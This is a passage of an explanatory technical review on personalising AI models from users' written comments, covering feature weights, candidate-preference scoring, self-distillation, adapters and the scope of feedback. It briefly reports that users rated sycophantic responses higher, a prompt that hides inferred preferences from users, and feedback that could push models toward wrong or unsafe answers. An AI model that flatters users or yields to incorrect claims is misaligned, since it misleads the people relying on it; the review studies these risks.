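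In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), how people responded to being questioned varied more between users than between tasks. A system could therefore learn whether a particular user prefers open questions, examples or no questions. The follow-up study of repeated use over three days had only three participants.

### Why a comment is harder to model than a ranking

A ranking has a fixed set of possible answers, and the Plackett-Luce model gives each one a probability. The probability of the observed answer under each possible preference is called the likelihood, and it is what a system needs in order to learn from the answer:

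P(preference given answer) is proportional to P(answer given preference) × P(preference)

Researchers have written likelihoods for several other kinds of feedback. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, has one for ratings and another for when a user stops a system. A comment has no fixed set of possible answers and no obvious formula for its likelihood. The chance that someone writes "too long, but keep the example" depends on their vocabulary, manners and patience as well as their preferences. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude that it is not feasible to model directly how people produce such sentences.

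The four main ways around this all use a language model to read the comment. Suppose a user asks how compound interest works, gets a 300-word explanation with a worked example, and writes "too long, but keep the example".

| Method | What the language model provides | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on features | A direction, size and confidence for each feature | −0.8 per 100 words, +0.5 for an example |
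| Probability of the comment | How likely the comment is under each candidate preference | 80% "short answers with examples" |
| Artificial comparisons | A response revised to follow the comment | The shorter answer with the example beats the original |
| Written profile | A summary in words | "Prefers shorter explanations. Include a worked example." |

### Mapping a comment to weights

The method of Sumers and colleagues identifies which features a comment refers to and how positive or negative the comment is about them. For example, "too long" is negative about length, and "keep the example" is positive about examples. The method then treats this sentiment as the sum of the user's weights on those features, plus a random error, and estimates the weights by regression.

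Abi Nader and colleagues use a language model for this step, in a method that teaches robots from both comments and physical corrections, such as a nudge to the steering wheel. The language model marks the features that the comment concerns, then suggests how far each feature's weight should move and gives a confidence, m, between 0 and 1. The system treats each suggestion as a noisy measurement of the true change. In one option, the spread of the noise is proportional to (1 − m)/m, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero.

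In the example, both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise variance is (1 − m)/m, where m is the language model's confidence. The model suggests a weight of −1 per 100 words with a confidence of 0.8, so the noise variance is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the new estimate is −1 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = −0.8. For the weight on including an example, it suggests +1 with a confidence of 0.5, so the noise variance is 1 and the new estimate is +0.5.

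These weights can then score any response, but they may not preserve what the user meant. If the example takes up 100 words, cutting it gains 0.8 for brevity and loses only 0.5, so the system would remove the one thing the user asked it to keep. The method treats the two halves of the comment as separate facts, whereas the user linked them with "but" to say that the example is worth its length. A developer could therefore add the condition that the example's weight must exceed the penalty for its words.

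### Scoring the comment under candidate preferences

Another approach is to list several candidate preferences and estimate how likely a person with each one would be to write the comment. For example, three candidates might start out equally likely: the user likes short answers with examples, likes short answers and doesn't care about examples, or likes long answers. The user could have phrased the comment in countless ways, so its exact wording is improbable under every candidate, but only the ratios between these likelihoods matter. If the ratios are 12:2:1, the candidates' probabilities become 80%, 13% and 7%.

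*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind for booking flights. Because there was no fixed set of answers, they trained a model to choose among sentences that earlier users had written. A general language model can score new wording directly, but its scores may favour a candidate description just because it shares words with the comment.

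HyperTrace keeps five written hypotheses about the user and weights them using the user's choices, rather than scoring the comment. After each choice, a language model scores the responses as a user matching each hypothesis would, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts those scores into a probability for the choice. The system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis. If two hypotheses start with equal weights, and the choice has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the first becomes twice as likely as the second.

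Shen and colleagues tested this method on 50 PRISM users. After 20 turns, it predicted their choices correctly 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which kept a single running summary. On 50 simulated users from another dataset, the figures were 38% and 30%. Keeping several hypotheses open therefore seems to help, although these tests used choices as evidence rather than comments. A system that collects comments could write its hypotheses from them and test those hypotheses against later choices.

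### Turning a comment into comparisons

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a comment to create artificial pairwise comparisons. GPT-4 generates prompts where the comment should apply, and the user's model answers them. The model then revises each answer to follow the comment, and the revised answer counts as preferred over the original. For "too long, but keep the example", the prompts might be questions about how inflation or mortgages work, and each preferred answer would be shorter but keep its example.

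The result has the same form as ordinary preference data, so any method for pairwise comparisons can use it, including those that update the model's weights. But a hundred comparisons made from one comment all depend on the same reading of it, so if that reading is wrong, they are all wrong. A system that counts them as independent answers from the user will be overconfident, much more so than with the pairs from a split ranking.

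The language model also determines the strength of preference in these data. Stephan and colleagues show that the comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of ln(p⁺/p⁻), where p⁺ is the probability that the language model writes a response when revising and p⁻ is the probability that it writes the same response normally. If the comment makes a short answer four times as likely, that answer's reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. The reward measures how much the comment changes the response's probability, which may have little to do with how strongly the user feels.

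### Keeping a written profile

The simplest option is to store the user's preferences as text and add them to later prompts. The user can read and correct this text, and the system doesn't need a list of features in advance. However, the text doesn't record how certain each preference is unless the developer adds that information.

This approach did poorly in the PRISM-X experiment. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. After seeing one response from each, participants preferred the model with a written description of them in its prompt 17.7% of the time, and the same kind of model without the description 22.0% of the time. They preferred a model trained on pooled PRISM ratings 28.5% of the time, and one that also learned from the individual's own ratings 31.8% of the time.

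This result has two caveats. The model with the description wrote shorter responses, and after adjustment for length its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The result also combines two kinds of description. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and employment, scored an average of 52 out of 100. Models given descriptions that included a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past ratings averaged 59, about the same as the model with no description.

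### What the user doesn't mention

The comment "Too long, but keep the example" doesn't mention tone. The user may not care about tone, may have liked it, or may have disliked it less than the length. Setting the weight on tone to zero and treating that value as known wrongly rules out the last two possibilities.

When a user doesn't mention a feature, it is safer to leave the estimate and its uncertainty unchanged, then ask about the feature if it would make a large difference to the next response, than to assume it is unimportant. One version of Sumers and colleagues' method makes that assumption, and it came close to human performance in their game. But the players sending messages could see what every shape was worth, and their only job was to teach. Someone who wants to understand compound interest has less reason to list everything they care about.

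People also tend to mention whatever stands out. Lin and colleagues give the example of a user who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. A system that looks only at the chosen flight might infer that the user likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline mattered most, but the user may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal.

Their system assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe lasting preferences. On 91 test games with human players, it was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used language only to identify a flight. Even users who described many preferences at once left the trade-offs between them unclear, so the system remained uncertain about price at first and became more certain over several bookings, as the available flights changed.

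### How much, and where it applies

A user who writes "too long" hasn't said how much shorter the answer should be. QuickLAP's confidence score is meant for this problem. In an example from Abi Nader and colleagues, "Stay away!" is ambiguous when a car is near both a cone and a puddle, while "Stay away from cones" justifies a larger and more confident change. If the language model's confidence about length were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the weight in the earlier example would move only to −0.2. The system could then let the user choose between a 200-word version and a 100-word version.

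The user also doesn't say where the comment applies, and may want short explanations of finance but long ones of history. Stephan and colleagues found that simply adding a comment to the prompt makes a model apply it too widely. Their example is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which shouldn't affect messages to friends.

They address this by also generating prompts that resemble the comment's subject but fall outside its scope, and training the model to keep its original answers to them. For example, if a comment asks for Python code without explanations, a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular should still get a normal answer. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, while the model followed the comments about as well as when they were included in the prompt. But a language model generates the out-of-scope prompts, so they may not match the scope the user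 intended.

HyperTrace gradually learns which topics a preference applies to. It labels each hypothesis about the user's preferences with a topic and widens the label only when the hypothesis also explains the user's choices on other topics. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that preferences about tone and reasoning style are often stable across tasks, while preferences about subject matter vary more. The most direct way to find out how widely a preference applies is to ask the user, "Should I keep all explanations this short, or just this one?"

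### When words and choices disagree

A stated preference is what someone says they want, while a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. One participant in the GATE study wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". The participant had probably not thought of universities when writing the rule. On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with user-written descriptions than with no information, although the difference may have been due to chance.

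PRISM shows a similar gap on a larger scale. What participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with what they later said had mattered when they chose a response. Kirk and colleagues suggest that differences between conversations, models or questions may explain some of this. For example, someone who values creativity may not need it when asking about a tax form.

Choices are not always a better guide than written preferences. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, on a ten-point scale. After adjusting for length and other traits, each extra point was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100, though few people would ask for flattery in writing. A user who writes that they want to eat less meat may keep choosing steak, and the written preference may be the one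 they want the system to follow.

The system can't settle such a conflict from the data alone, so it should ask the user about it. It might write, "You asked for plant-based dinners but have picked steak three times. Should I suggest both?" It should also store the statement and the choices separately, so that the user can later correct either one.

### Gaps filled by the reading model

All four methods depend on a language model, and its assumptions about people may lead it to infer more than the evidence supports. In one example from *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), a user often wrote in metaphors and analogies, and the model inferred that the user might prefer figurative language, though someone who writes that way may still want plain answers.

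Demographic facts make such guesses more likely. A model given only a user's age and job has to infer the rest from what it has learned about similar people, which may amount to a stereotype. The low score for demographic descriptions in PRISM-X is consistent with this, although those models' shorter responses may also have contributed.

One remedy is to make the system treat its inferences as guesses. The prompt in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) gives each inferred preference a weight from 1 to 5 for how well the user's history supports it. It instructs the model to treat these preferences as tentative and to apply only those relevant to the current request, if any. But it also instructs the model not to mention them, so the user cannot correct them. A developer could instead show the user each inference next to the words that led to it and ask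 whether it is right.

### Inferences that users can edit

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this kind of confirmation with 899 people. Their method describes in words what it infers from people's choices. To find features that have names, a language model first lists reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth, action intensity and humour for films. The language model also judges which of two options scores higher on each dimension, and a regression links these judgements to the 4,096 unnamed features that represent each option.

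In the experiments, 450 people made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and 449 made 20 choices between films. One group only made choices. The system showed a second group three inferences after each choice, and participants affirmed or removed each one. A third group could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

The system averages these reactions for each dimension. Suppose it infers scores for humour of 2, 1, 2 and −1 from four choices, and the user affirms the first three and removes the last. A removed inference counts as zero, so the average is (2 + 1 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.25. The rescaled average becomes a target. The system fits the user's weights to their choices as usual, but adds a penalty that grows with the squared distance from the target. The parameter μ sets the penalty's strength.

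The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the system predicted choices it had not used for fitting.

| Change to the system | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding affirm-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding five-level feedback | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The largest gain came from the named dimensions, which required nothing extra from the user. Feedback on the inferences helped in three cases out of four, but affirming and removing inferences about films made no detectable difference, perhaps because a removal is ambiguous. Someone who removes "likes action" may dislike action films or may have picked this film for another reason, but the system records indifference in both cases. The five-level scale would have let the user distinguish between the two.

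In every condition, participants preferred the profiles that included their feedback, and the preference was stronger for films than for dilemmas. Even the film group whose feedback did not improve accuracy preferred them, so people's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts their choices. Participants may have preferred these profiles because they recognised their own corrections in them.

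The system that participants used also gave their feedback too much weight. It set μ to 2, but Wojtowicz and colleagues later found that the values that predicted best were mostly between 0.01 and 1. The accuracy figures in the table use these values, so a developer would need a small pilot study to get similar results. Feedback helped most after only a few choices and less as choices accumulated.

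These participants reacted to sentences by choosing from a fixed set of answers. This avoids having to model open comments, but it meant they couldn't mention a nut allergy. Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but didn't test them with people. Those dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas, so they would miss much of what users might care about.

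### Learning from human critiques

Comments can also show a reward model what to look for in a response. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding correct choices, but with only two options, it can easily choose correctly for a bad reason, which training then reinforces.

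EnGRICH uses 60,000 pairs of responses, each with a record of which one was preferred. For 12,000 of them, a person also wrote a critique. From these critiques, a second model learns to list the key points that a good critique of any given pair should make. A third model checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The critique's score is:

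score = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Suppose the key points are that a response is too long and that its example is useful. A critique that mentions only the length scores 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If it also calls the example useless, it scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, because a wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one. The reward model receives this score, multiplied by a constant, in addition to its reward for a correct choice, but it gets nothing for a good critique that ends in the wrong choice.

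The researchers trained two language models and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. When rewarded only for correct choices, Qwen3-4B scored 65.9% and Gemma3-12B 67.4%. EnGRICH raised these figures to 69.2% and 70.3%. It also produced sounder critiques. For Gemma, 17% of correct choices came with a critique that disagreed with the human critique's main argument, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for key points.

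Most of the benefit came from applying what was learned from the critiques to pairs without them. When the researchers used key points only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4%, no better than with rewards for correct choices alone. Extending critiques to other pairs in this way is promising for personalisation, where comments will always be scarcer than choices.

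However, Li and colleagues pooled critiques from many annotators, so the key points reflect what annotators generally consider important. If annotators usually object to long answers, the reward model will penalise them, even for a user who likes detail. To personalise the model, the system would have to draw key points from that user's own comments, and one person might write a few dozen rather than 12,000.

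## Training a model on a user's written feedback

A system can apply a user's comment to later conversations by storing the comment, or a profile based on it, and adding that text to each new prompt. Alternatively, it can train the model on the comment, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the model follows the comment without having it in the prompt.

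### Prompt or weights

Text in the prompt takes effect immediately. The user can edit it or delete a line, and a developer can use it with a different model later. However, the model has to process the text again with every request. On the dataset used in *RPMem* (2026), putting a user's full history in the prompt took an average of about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A short profile uses far fewer tokens, but the system then has to decide what to include.

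Training a model on feedback takes more compute at first than supplying the feedback in a prompt, but less afterwards. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) treat persistence as the main difference between the two. Feedback in a prompt improves one episode unless the system stores it, while feedback used in training affects every later interaction. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the models they had trained on past interactions used less compute to answer than systems that looked those interactions up, and that the amount didn't grow with the number of interactions.

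Developers usually train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each user can have a separate adapter, and deleting it removes everything learned from that user's feedback. But training spreads the effect of each comment across the adapter's parameters, so the user can't read individual comments there. The developer can remove a comment only by keeping the original comments and retraining the adapter without that one. If many users share the adapter, one person's deletion request means retraining it for everyone.

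The two approaches can also be combined. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* describes a system that writes notes about what each user seems to want. On a flight-booking task, adding these notes to the prompt raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 41.7% to 46.8% without further training. Training the model as well raised it to 76.0%. The training data came from 624 users, so much of that gain probably reflects a better general ability to infer preferences from flight choices. The trained model still received each user's notes in its prompt, which is attractive because it keeps individual preferences in text that the user can edit, rather than in the model's weights.

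### Training on revised responses

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to train on comments. The model writes a response, a person comments on it, and the model revises the response to follow the comment. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to write the revised response directly from the original prompt.

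Training a model on its own revised answers only works if it can follow the user's comments when revising. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by asking models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest alone. Only the largest models they tried, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded with any regularity. Much smaller models can now revise their answers, but Li and colleagues point out that a model correcting one fact may also change the answer's organisation or style, and that the model is then trained as if the user had wanted those changes too.

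In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) attached a written comment to each collected response instead of revising it, then trained the model to produce that response when given both the prompt and the comment. After training, a developer puts the desired comment, such as "Nontoxic", in the prompt. Poor responses are useful too, because they show the model what unfavourable comments refer to. The method reduced toxic output more than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched PPO on summaries with 20% of the samples. However, the model learns what comments mean and not what a particular user wants, so the desired comment has to stay in the prompt.

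### Self-distillation from a user's reply

A model that gives a poor first answer can often fix it once the user complains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to train the model without needing a revised answer. The method, a form of self-distillation, uses the same model as both teacher and student but shows the user's reply only to the teacher.

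1. The model writes a response, and the user replies.
2. The system adds the reply to the original prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as guidance. It then calculates how probable each token of the existing response has become.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model behaves more as it would have done if it had known what the user was going to say.

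The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = the sum over positions in the response of KL(student, teacher)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. At each position, it is the sum of S × ln(S/T) over all possible next tokens, where S is the student's probability for a token and T is the teacher's.

In one of the paper's examples, the user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose that after "YES", the student gives a probability of 0.6 to a comma and 0.4 to stopping. The teacher, which has the user's reply in its prompt, gives 0.1 to the comma and 0.9 to stopping. The loss at this position is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75. One gradient step of size 1 on the log-odds would lower the student's probability for the comma from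 0.6 to about 0.45.

In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token the model wrote at each position. They multiply the update that would make this token more likely by ln(T/S). For the comma, this factor is ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, so training makes the comma less likely. For "YES", the two probabilities would be almost equal, so the update would be close to zero. Averaged over many responses, this shortcut changes the weights in the same way as the full sum.

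Training on a user's written feedback corrects the part of the response that caused the complaint, whereas a pairwise comparison shows only that one whole response was better. It also uses the comment as written, so it doesn't need separate weights for qualities such as length and examples. If a user writes "too long, but keep the example", a teacher model that understands the comment should make digressions less likely and leave the example alone.

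Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that the method implicitly maximises the user's hidden reward. Their argument assumes that the model treats the reply as evidence according to Bayes' rule. Taken literally, this assumption would often make the method do the opposite of what the user wants. Suppose the model writes long and short answers equally often, and users reply "too long" to 80% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer that gets this reply has an 89% chance of being long, so training would make long answers more common. In practice the method can avoid this because the prompt tells the teacher to use the reply as guidance for a better answer, so the case for the method rests on experiments rather than on the theoretical argument.

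### Results on real conversations

In the first experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a collection filtered for signs of user feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 user replies, all to answers written by older OpenAI models. Most scores rose a little after training. Li and colleagues later ran the same training method on 15,000 examples from a related collection, as a baseline for their own method, and scores fell. The table shows both sets of results for Qwen3-8B.

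| Test | Kleine Buening: before | After | Li: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 60.5 |

Neither result is conclusive. The gain on IFEval is about six of its 541 prompts, and researchers may put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method. The data also differed. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on unfiltered conversations, the AlpacaEval score rose to only 50.7, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. This is a reason to filter replies before training on them.

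An LLM judge scores AlpacaEval, and automatic checks score the other two tests. All three measure general quality, and the training data pooled everyone's replies, so these results don't show whether the training can fit a model to one user.

### Personalisation with simulated users

To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. Qwen3-8B replied to each summary written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers trained the smaller model on those replies. After 50 interactions, or about three updates of the weights, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 they won more than 95%. In some cases, training worked better than putting a full description of the user's preferences in the prompt.

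Qwen3-8B served as both the simulated user and the judge, with the same description of the user in each role. The result shows that a model can learn preferences from another model's feedback, but the judge and the simulated user may apply the same standard for "casual". For a harder set of preferences, the researchers found Qwen3-8B too unreliable in both roles and used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The model being trained learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

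Real users also give less usable feedback than simulated ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, supported by the response and possible to act on. It judged 97.0% of simulated feedback fully usable, compared with 50.4% of real feedback. Matching the kinds of task hardly narrowed the gap. At these rates, 50 simulated replies contain about as much usable feedback as 96 real ones. These figures exclude the many real users who give no feedback.

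Self-distillation seems to cope with replies unrelated to the response. If a user asks for an email and then writes "What is 27*4?", the student's and teacher's probabilities are nearly the same, so training changes the model little. The researchers showed this with a small set of examples. They also found that a change of subject sometimes counted as mild approval, although a user may move on because the answer was unhelpful.

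### Persona Learning from Feedback

Training a separate adapter for every user requires many comments from each. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead train a few adapters that many users can share. Each adapter represents one way of helping, called a persona. For single answers, there are four personas: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. For tutoring, one persona explains directly and the other asks questions.

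During training, each adapter answers requests, and a language model critiques its responses, identifying what to change and what to keep. The teacher is the original model with the persona's description and this critique in its prompt. As in the previous method, the adapter learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token of the adapter's response. For tutoring, the critique is a simulated student's next message.

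The main addition is a gate that switches off training on responses that are already satisfactory. Without it, the concise adapter would keep training on answers that are already short enough. The loss is still an average over every token in the batch, including tokens from responses the gate excludes. If one response in four needs work and all are equally long, the update is a quarter of the size it would be if the system averaged over that response alone. Training therefore slows as the adapter improves and fewer responses need work.

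A second component, the router, reads each request and selects one adapter or combines two. It combines them by adding together their changes to the model's weights, and it can also subtract some of the changes made by the adapters for the opposite personas. For a warm and concise answer, the mixture might be 0.625 each of the warm and concise adapters and −0.125 each of the impersonal and thorough ones.

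The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the full system on 499 single requests, counting a tie as half a win.

| Alternative | Full system preferred |
|---|---|
| Persona descriptions in the prompt, chosen by the same router | 61.7% |
| Self-distillation from the descriptions, without critiques | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuning on responses the teacher wrote | 54.4% |

The second row isolates the value of comments about particular responses. The third row suggests only a small advantage over the older approach of training on improved responses. In a separate comparison, the judge preferred the gated version to the version without the gate 61% of the time. For tutoring, the gate helped the adapter that asks questions (55%) and made little difference to the one that explains directly.

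Language models served as the critic, the students and the judge in these tests. The researchers also assigned the preferences and rewrote each request to express one, for example by adding "Keep it friendly and short, please!" The system therefore didn't have to retain any information about a user. Shared personas have the same limitation as user types, since someone who wants warmth in some messages and none in others fits neither adapter.

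### When a comment spreads too far

A user who reads an explanation of compound interest and writes "make this shorter" could mean at least three things, and each calls for a different response from the system.

| What the user meant | What to store | Sign that the system misread it |
|---|---|---|
| This answer is too long | Nothing after this conversation | The user starts asking for more detail |
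| Explanations of finance should be short | A preference labelled with its topic | Answers about history shrink too |
| All answers should be short | A general preference | If stored too narrowly, the user has to repeat the comment |

The self-distillation loss has no term that distinguishes these cases. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email in a more formal tone, and training makes "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the model to write more formal work emails in future. But messages to friends may become more formal too, depending on how the model generalises. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated requests before and after training.

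Stephan and colleagues' 2024 method, which also trains on prompts outside a comment's scope, starts with a single rule and a guess at where it applies. A real message may contain several requests, each with its own scope, so three 2026 methods try to sort the requests before the model learns from them.

### Keeping only the rules that will be useful again

*Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits each message into rules and labels each rule as lasting or specific to the request. Given the comment "Make this shorter, and say the meeting has moved to Tuesday", the system would keep a rule about short emails and discard the one about Tuesday. It stores the lasting rules as text and adds them to later prompts. Training teaches the model to sort comments and follow the stored rules, while the user's own preferences stay in the stored text.

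During training, the system scores each updated set of rules by averaging four parts. Three parts measure whether the rules capture the right preferences for length, use of the first person, and a feature of style such as exclamation marks. The fourth is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of request-specific details kept by mistake. An update that gets all three preferences right but keeps one such detail, such as "Tuesday", scores (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The score is zero if the system changes the rules when the comment contained no lasting preference, or leaves them unchanged when the comment contained one.

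Wang and colleagues tested this on emails, posts, abstracts, and reviews of businesses and products. They scored responses on the same three preferences and on whether details from earlier requests had leaked in, using fixed formulas rather than an LLM judge. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored rules | 70.4 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
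| Whole comment in the next prompt | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Splitting into rules, no training | 69.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Training only the writing of responses | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Training, with one decision for the whole comment | 78.9 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| Training, with a decision for each rule | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

Carrying the whole comment into the next request did no better than ignoring it, and with Qwen3-4B it lowered the score by five points, as one would expect if repeating one-off instructions does harm. Most of the improvement, though, came from training the model to write responses that score well. Sorting the rules added about two points, and only when the model decided on each rule separately.

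The comments were synthetic. The system used the scoring formulas to find faults in a response, labelled each fault as lasting or temporary, and had a language model express them as feedback. Every comment therefore had a correct division into lasting and temporary parts, whereas a real user may not know whether "shorter" is a lasting wish.

### Separating requirements from refinements

Li and colleagues instead ask whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy the comment. If so, the comment is a "Fix". For example, "I said YES or NO only" is a Fix because the user had already asked for a one-word answer. If a correct answer could do without the requested change, the comment is a "Spec", such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy. Anything unclear, contradictory or unrelated is "Null", and the model doesn't learn from it. Qwen3-8B classified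 19% of the parts of real users' messages as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

One adapter learns the Fixes by self-distillation, with a second term in the loss that holds it close to the original model:

loss = KL(student, teacher) + 0.5 × KL(student, original model)

In the earlier example, the original model gave the comma a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.1. Training on the first term alone would bring the student to 0.1. With both terms and a fixed teacher, the loss is lowest when the student's probability is about 0.21, so the student moves most of the way to the teacher.

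A second adapter learns from the Specs. Given the request and the first adapter's answer, it either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. It led to edits in fewer than one in five answers on every test.

The table shows what happened when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real conversations and removed parts of the method.

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
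| Original model | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| Fixes and Specs in one adapter | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| Second adapter never trained to leave answers alone | 72.2 | 46.4 |

Treating refinements as general requirements removed almost all of the gain. The last row shows a more visible failure, where the model changes answers that needed no change and breaks instructions it had previously followed. The researchers don't report what caused each error, but both results support being selective about applying feedback.

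This method improves one model for everyone and doesn't track who made each comment. A developer of a personalised system could adapt it by training the shared model on Fixes and storing each user's Specs in that user's profile. Some comments will be wrongly sorted into Fixes or Specs. On samples of real feedback, a separate language model agreed with 84% of the Fix labels and 83% of the Spec labels.

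### Waiting for more evidence

One comment often isn't enough to decide how broadly a preference applies, but several may be. The system in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* therefore delays this decision. It divides a user's history into chunks and writes a separate set of possible preferences for each. It then compares up to five sets at once, merging those that agree and revising those that later evidence contradicts. If "shorter" appears only in one chunk about finance, the model has a reason not to treat it as a general preference. Both the student and the teacher receive the resulting preference notes during self-distillation.

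The researchers used three small models to compare this with self-distillation from the raw history. The ranges below cover all three models and are for the version that also keeps a summary of each chunk.

| Test | Raw history | Notes and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback, win rate against the original model | 84.5–89.0% | 88.2–92.1% |
| Facts and preferences from several conversations, win rate | 57.3–69.7% | 61.9–71.8% |
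| Flight choices, accuracy | 61.8–74.4% | 64.9–75.3% |

The gains are modest but appear for every model on every test. A simulated user wrote the feedback. An LLM judge determined the results in the first two rows, while the flight task has known answers. When models were given the raw history, their performance on the written feedback task declined in later interactions, even with twice as much room for the history. Continually rewriting a single summary was even riskier. It reduced one model's accuracy on the flight task from 61.8% to 50.5%, and the researchers found that such updates can carry early errors forward or let recent events overwrite preferences that still hold.

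### When preferences change

When a preference is outdated, the user has to keep making the same correction. If the preference is in the prompt, the user or the system can change one line. *TSUBASA* (2026) warns against simply deleting the old entry, because this erases the history that explains the change. Instead, it reconciles the old and new entries and records when each applied. For example, the entry "wanted short explanations until March, now studying for an exam and wants detail" leaves open that the user may want short explanations again after the exam.

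A model needs more training to reverse a preference stored in its weights. To test how well a model adapts, Kleine Buening and colleagues switched a simulated user's preferences to their opposites after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon followed the new preferences, but the simulated user kept giving feedback throughout. A real user might stop giving feedback before the model had adapted.

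With shared adapters, the system can respond to a change in a user's preferences by selecting a different adapter, without retraining. In a test by Shen and colleagues, simulated students switched their preferred teaching style at a random point in a lesson without announcing it. The router, which selects the adapter, could respond one turn later, after the student's first objection. Students raised no objection in 76.7% of their replies over the whole lesson, compared with 79.2% when the system knew about the switch in advance. The system can only switch between styles that the developer has already trained.

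### When the comment is mistaken

A user may also be wrong. Suppose the model calculates that £1,000 at 5% compound interest grows to £1,102.50 in two years, and the user replies, "No, it's £1,100." If the teacher switches to £1,100, self-distillation makes the correct figure less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to push the model towards misleading or unsafe answers. Training a separate adapter for each user would at least confine the damage to that user.

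Storing the comment as text doesn't remove the problem. Tayal and colleagues note that a stored error can keep influencing later answers. However, it is easier to find and correct than an error trained into the model. In either case, a warning sign is that the model starts yielding to the user on questions with a known answer, so a developer should include some of these questions in the fixed set of test requests.

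*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* recommends separating a user's preferences from their factual claims, and not treating approval as evidence that an answer is correct. The system can store a preference such as "Show me the total first", but it should check a claim such as "It's £1,100" before any training. In this case, it should explain that the second year's interest also applies to the first year's £50.

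## Choosing a format and combining several in one session

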